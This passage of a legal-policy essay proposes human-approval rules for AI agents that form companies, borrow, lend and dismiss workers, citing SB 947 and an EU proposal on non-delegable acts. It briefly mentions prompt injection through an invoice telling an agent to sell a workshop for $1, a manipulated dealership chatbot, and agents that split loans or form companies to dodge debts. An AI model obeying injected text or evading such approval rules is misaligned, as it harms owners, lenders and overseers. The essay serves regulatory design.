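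A year later, Newsom signed SB 947, a narrower successor to SB 7. It became law on 30 September 2026 and will apply from 1 July 2027 (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). It drops the advance notices that Newsom had criticised and refers to employees, whereas SB 7 also covered independent contractors. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), an employer that relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone must have a human corroborate the result using the underlying data or other relevant information. The employer may not act on a result that the human cannot corroborate or finds misleading.

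This would probably have covered the dismissal at Andon Market if the law had applied in August 2026. A human at Andon Labs would then have had to check Luna's recommendation against evidence such as the worker's attendance record.

California adopted other human-only rules in the same month. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) lists laws that require public school employees and contractors to be human, stop the state university from replacing its faculty with AI, and keep clinical decisions with licensed health workers. These laws mostly protect jobs or the people a decision affects. A rule on forming companies or borrowing would also have to protect outsiders who deal with the company.

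### A list of non-delegable acts

*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, working paper first posted 16 April 2026) proposes that EU law list the transactions that AI agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. The list could include selling a company's core assets, changing its corporate structure and making commitments above a set value, such as €1 million. Agents could conclude all other transactions, and a contract would not be invalid merely because no human had reviewed it.

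German law already limits human representatives in a similar way. Hacker and Holweg explain that a general commercial agent there has no authority to sell the whole business or its land. Lawmakers have a further reason to limit AI agents, because outsiders can manipulate them through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agents read. An invoice might contain a line telling the bicycle agent to sell the workshop for $1.

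The list is mainly meant to protect the company that uses the agent, so it would not address every concern behind human-only rules. The bicycle company's $50,000 loan would fall far below a €1 million threshold. An agent could also stay under the threshold by borrowing €40,000 from each of 25 lenders, for a total of €1 million, so the threshold should count related loans together. Hacker and Holweg also suggest that the whole regime might be optional, in which case a company could avoid the list by not opting in.

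Four questions would help lawmakers choose acts that endanger other people as well:

- Does the act create a new legal person?
- Does it affect the rights of people who never agreed to it?
- Is it hard to undo?
- Can software repeat it cheaply at scale?

A new legal person can shield its owner from debts. People affected by an act they never agreed to had no chance to protect themselves. If a mistake would be hard to undo, there is reason to check the act beforehand, because a penalty may come too late. Scale also matters, because software can repeat one harmful act thousands of times.

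*The Interposition Problem*, an essay on a European Commission forum, offers a comparable set of tests for personal AI assistants: whether somebody can undo the action, how serious its consequences are, whether it expresses something essential about the user, and whether a human has time to review it. The test about the user's identity helps explain why people reserve marriage and voting for themselves, but it has little bearing on a loan to buy bicycles.

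| Act | New legal person? | Affects people who never agreed? | Hard to undo? | Easy to repeat at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a company | Yes | Yes, people it later injures can usually claim only from the company | Partly; its owner can dissolve it, but unpaid debts remain | Yes, an LLC can cost about $100 |
| Borrowing | No | Sometimes; a lender with security can take assets that other creditors hoped to claim | Yes, once the company has spent the money | Only if lenders agree |
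| Lending | No | Rarely | A refusal is often easy to reverse, but an unaffordable loan is not | Yes, one program can decide thousands of applications |
| Hiring | No | Rarely | Hiring usually is not, but a dismissal can be | Screening is; employing people costs wages |

Forming a company is the strongest candidate for a list of human-only activities. Borrowing is harder to classify. A legislature could list loans above a certain share of a company's assets, or loans secured on everything the company owns, and let agents take out smaller ones.

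The main danger in lending is that a program repeats the same mistake thousands of times. A human who approved each loan separately might never notice the pattern, so regular audits of the program would do more good. Article 22 of the GDPR already lets Europeans ask for human intervention when software refuses them credit.

The answers about hiring support a human-only rule for dismissals more than one for job offers. The strictest rules in the EU and California similarly apply when software may end or interrupt somebody's work.

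These questions cover only the harm an act can do, so they do not address gradual disempowerment. A legislature that wanted people to keep the skills needed to run an economy might reserve lending and hiring for humans even if every answer in the table were "no".

### Defining the AI and the human's part

Drafters often begin by defining AI, which is difficult. Ohio's bill would cover even simple rules-based logic. The EU's AI Act has a narrower definition, based on a system's ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the Act does not define "agent". SB 7 defined an automated decision system broadly but excluded spam filters, calculators and databases, a list that would need updating as software changed.

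A rule that requires a human can often avoid having to define AI. Delaware's requirement that directors be natural persons excludes AI agents without mentioning them. Likewise, the EU requires a human to make any decision to end a worker's account, so a company would break the rule by leaving that decision to either an advanced agent or a spreadsheet. Lawmakers need a definition of AI only if the duty arises when a company uses AI, as with a duty to disclose that software runs the business.

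Defining what the human must do is harder. The phrase "taken by a human being" might or might not cover a manager who clicks "approve" on every recommendation. A ban on relying "solely" on software is weaker, because almost any human contribution could satisfy it. SB 7 added a duty of human review if the employer relied "primarily" on the software, but Fisher Phillips' *California set to restrict AI use in the workplace* found no clear guidance on how to tell "primarily" from "solely".

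SB 947's duty to corroborate is an improvement because it gives the human a task that someone else can check. A rule on large loans could do the same by requiring the person approving the loan to compare the sales figures with the company's bank statements and record any discrepancy, and by giving that person the power to refuse. This might take half an hour, but a small company might take out only two such loans a year.

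Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* would give less weight to whether a human is nominally involved than to who gave the system its authority. Choosing to let an agent act without prior review would place legal duties on the organisation. This works well for ordinary purchases, since the company can pay for its own mistakes, but less well for forming companies, because whoever gave the agent its authority may be trying to avoid paying.

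The rule must also cover agents that delegate. If the woman authorises one agent to spend $5,000 and it creates ten others, they should not be able to spend $5,000 each. Blycha and colleagues propose giving every sub-agent a digital credential derived from the credential of the agent that created it. The new credential could not authorise spending above the original limit, and the accountable human could see a record of what each sub-agent did.

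### Who has to prove it

An injured worker or unpaid supplier usually cannot know whether a human took part in a decision, because the company has the records. It would therefore be reasonable to require the company to prove that it complied once somebody raises a genuine doubt.

The Platform Work Directive partly addresses the problem of proof. Courts can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. If a worker shows facts suggesting that the platform dismissed them for using their rights, the platform must prove that it had another reason. But the directive does not specify who must prove that a human decided to end the account.

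A more general European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have required companies to disclose evidence and allowed courts to presume that certain breaches of duty had caused the harm. The European Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to Legal 500.

The quality of the records matters too. Blycha and colleagues warn that an approval given in a workplace chat on Slack has uncertain legal effect and is weaker evidence. They propose that the approver use a formal channel that the other company's system can verify. A lender could then check that an authorised person had approved the loan before paying it out. This check would prove who approved the loan, but not that they had read the loan agreement, so the record should also include the documents they opened and any changes they made.

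Putting the burden of proof on the company suits civil claims and administrative fines. If a director might go to prison, the prosecution should still have to prove the case.

### What should happen after a breach

Making an unauthorised act void may punish the wrong party, though it sounds like the strictest response. Suppose the bicycle company borrows $50,000, gives the lender security over its bicycles and later fails. The bicycles sell for $40,000, and the company owes other creditors $30,000. If the loan is valid, the lender receives all $40,000.

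Now suppose the loan is void because no human approved it, and the security fails with it. At best, the lender can claim its $50,000 alongside the other creditors. The company has $40,000 to meet claims of $80,000, so each creditor receives half of what it is owed. The lender gets $25,000, which is $15,000 less than before. The company that broke the rule pays nothing extra, while the lender bears this loss and may not have known that no human approved the loan.

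Making unapproved contracts void also lets a company gamble at its supplier's expense. Suppose its agent orders 100 bicycles for $300 each without the required approval. If the market price falls to $250 before delivery, the company can cite its own breach to cancel the order and save $5,000. If the price rises, it can keep quiet and take the bicycles.

The law of representatives tries to prevent this kind of unfairness. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) explains that this law protects outsiders from having to find out who is ultimately responsible. A company may be bound by an act it did not authorise if a reasonable outsider would think it had.

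A legislature could instead make the contract voidable, meaning that it stays valid until someone with the right to cancel it does so. If only the supplier had that right, it could either hold the company to the bicycle order or cancel it. This would protect the supplier but could also let it escape a bad bargain, so the right should expire quickly.

Hacker and Holweg propose an "authority traffic light" to protect outsiders. A company would choose a standard grade of authority for its agent. A colour would show the grade to people, and a digital certificate would show it to other software. A limit on the agent's authority would affect outsiders only if they knew, or should have known, about it.

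The paper does not assign particular powers to each colour. For the bicycle agent, green might allow it to order stock for up to $5,000, amber might require a named human to confirm a loan, and red might bar it from selling the workshop. If the woman had privately told the agent to borrow no more than $20,000, a lender who had not seen this limit could still enforce a $50,000 loan, unless the agent's certificate showed the limit.

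This would also help a company against a customer who tricks its software. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot that a user manipulated into agreeing to an obviously absurd offer. They also write that Air Canada's chatbot could have shown that it had authority to sell tickets but not to grant rebates, and anything it declared about rebates would then have had no effect. But that might have made it harder for Jake Moffatt to recover the money. Unlike a bank's software, which can read a certificate, a grieving passenger may not notice a coloured label, so consumers should probably keep their claims for misleading information.

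| Consequence | Who bears the cost | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| The act is void | The other party, if it relied on the act | A dismissal, because voiding it helps the worker |
| The other party may cancel | The company | Contracts that neither side has yet carried out |
| The company is bound | The company | Ordinary purchases and loans |
| A human is personally liable | Whoever removed or bypassed the required human | Companies that have too little money to pay |
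| The company pays a fine | The company, but victims receive nothing from it | Frequent breaches that each cause little harm |

A fine must be large enough to deter violations. SB 947 sets a penalty of $500 per violation. If officials caught one violation in ten, the average penalty would be $50 per violation, which may be less than an hour of a manager's time costs. With the Illinois maximum of $10,000, the average would be $1,000. Breaches of the EU's rule can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

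Voiding a company's formation would be worse than voiding one contract, because it could leave all the company's creditors with no one to collect from. EU company law guards against this by limiting the grounds on which courts may annul a company and by providing that annulment does not by itself invalidate the company's contracts. A human-only rule on formation should likewise keep the company in existence until its debts are settled.

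### A sample clause for forming a company

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any statute or bill. It would sit alongside a country's existing company law.

> (1) Every company must have an accountable person. This must be a natural person who has verified their identity, has agreed to the role and can in practice stop any software that acts for the company. (2) The registry may register a company only after its accountable person has personally approved its name, owners and purpose. Software may prepare and file the application. (3) Someone who holds the role in name but merely follows instructions from another person or from software is not an accountable person. (4) If the registry or a court has reason to doubt that a company complies, the company must prove that it does. (5) A breach does not invalidate the company or its contracts. If a company has had no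 accountable person for 30 days, its owners and anyone who knowingly keeps its software running are liable for debts it takes on after that. At the request of the registry or a creditor, a court may appoint someone to wind the company up.

The clause requires a human to approve the company's formation and to hold a position in the company afterwards. It does not define AI, because a company would need an accountable person whether or not it used AI.

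Suppose the owner of a bicycle company pays a student $500 to be its accountable person, and the student approves whatever the agent proposes. Under subsection (3), such a nominee does not count. From the thirty-first day, the owner is liable for the company's new debts, so a wholesaler owed $8,000 of those debts can claim it from the owner.

The wholesaler first has to learn about the arrangement, and the registry cannot investigate every company, though it could start with people who hold the role in hundreds of them. It is harder to judge an experienced manager who has accepted all of the agent's proposals for a year because they were good. On paper, this manager looks much like the student, so a court would have to ask whether the manager understood the proposals and could have refused one without losing the job.

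The bicycle company wants to put its delivery robots in a subsidiary. It can own the subsidiary because the clause does not require human owners, but the subsidiary needs its own accountable person. The woman can take on that role too, and doing so takes a few minutes.

This rule would also hinder an agent that wanted to form Company B and leave its debts behind in Company A. Company A's lender could search for other companies with the same accountable person. The agent would also have to find a human to approve Company B. If that person was part of the scheme, they could approve it, and the lender would have to rely on the existing law against transfers that cheat creditors.

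Subsection (5) makes owners liable, but a subsidiary's owner may be a company with no assets, so the subsection also covers anyone who knowingly keeps the software running. It would not help a pedestrian hit by the subsidiary's robot when the subsidiary had a genuine accountable person but no money, a case where only insurance or a capital requirement would help.

A human client complies with the rule if she reads and approves the proposed company's name, owners and purpose, even if her AI agent then files the paperwork. A formation service could use one agent to file for 1,000 clients in a day, provided each client had approved their own company.

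A founder would break the rule if she gave an AI agent her identity code and told it to form whatever companies it needed. The registry would see the same code as if she had approved each company herself. It could require a new photograph or passport check at each approval, which would add a few minutes for an honest founder and make mass formation much slower.

The clause also has to deal with Bayern's plan, in which the founder forms an LLC, binds it to follow software and then leaves. After 30 days there might be no owner to hold liable and nobody knowingly running the software. The lender could still ask a court to wind up the company. The court's appointee could sell the bicycles and close the bank account, but could not move any crypto without the agent's private key.
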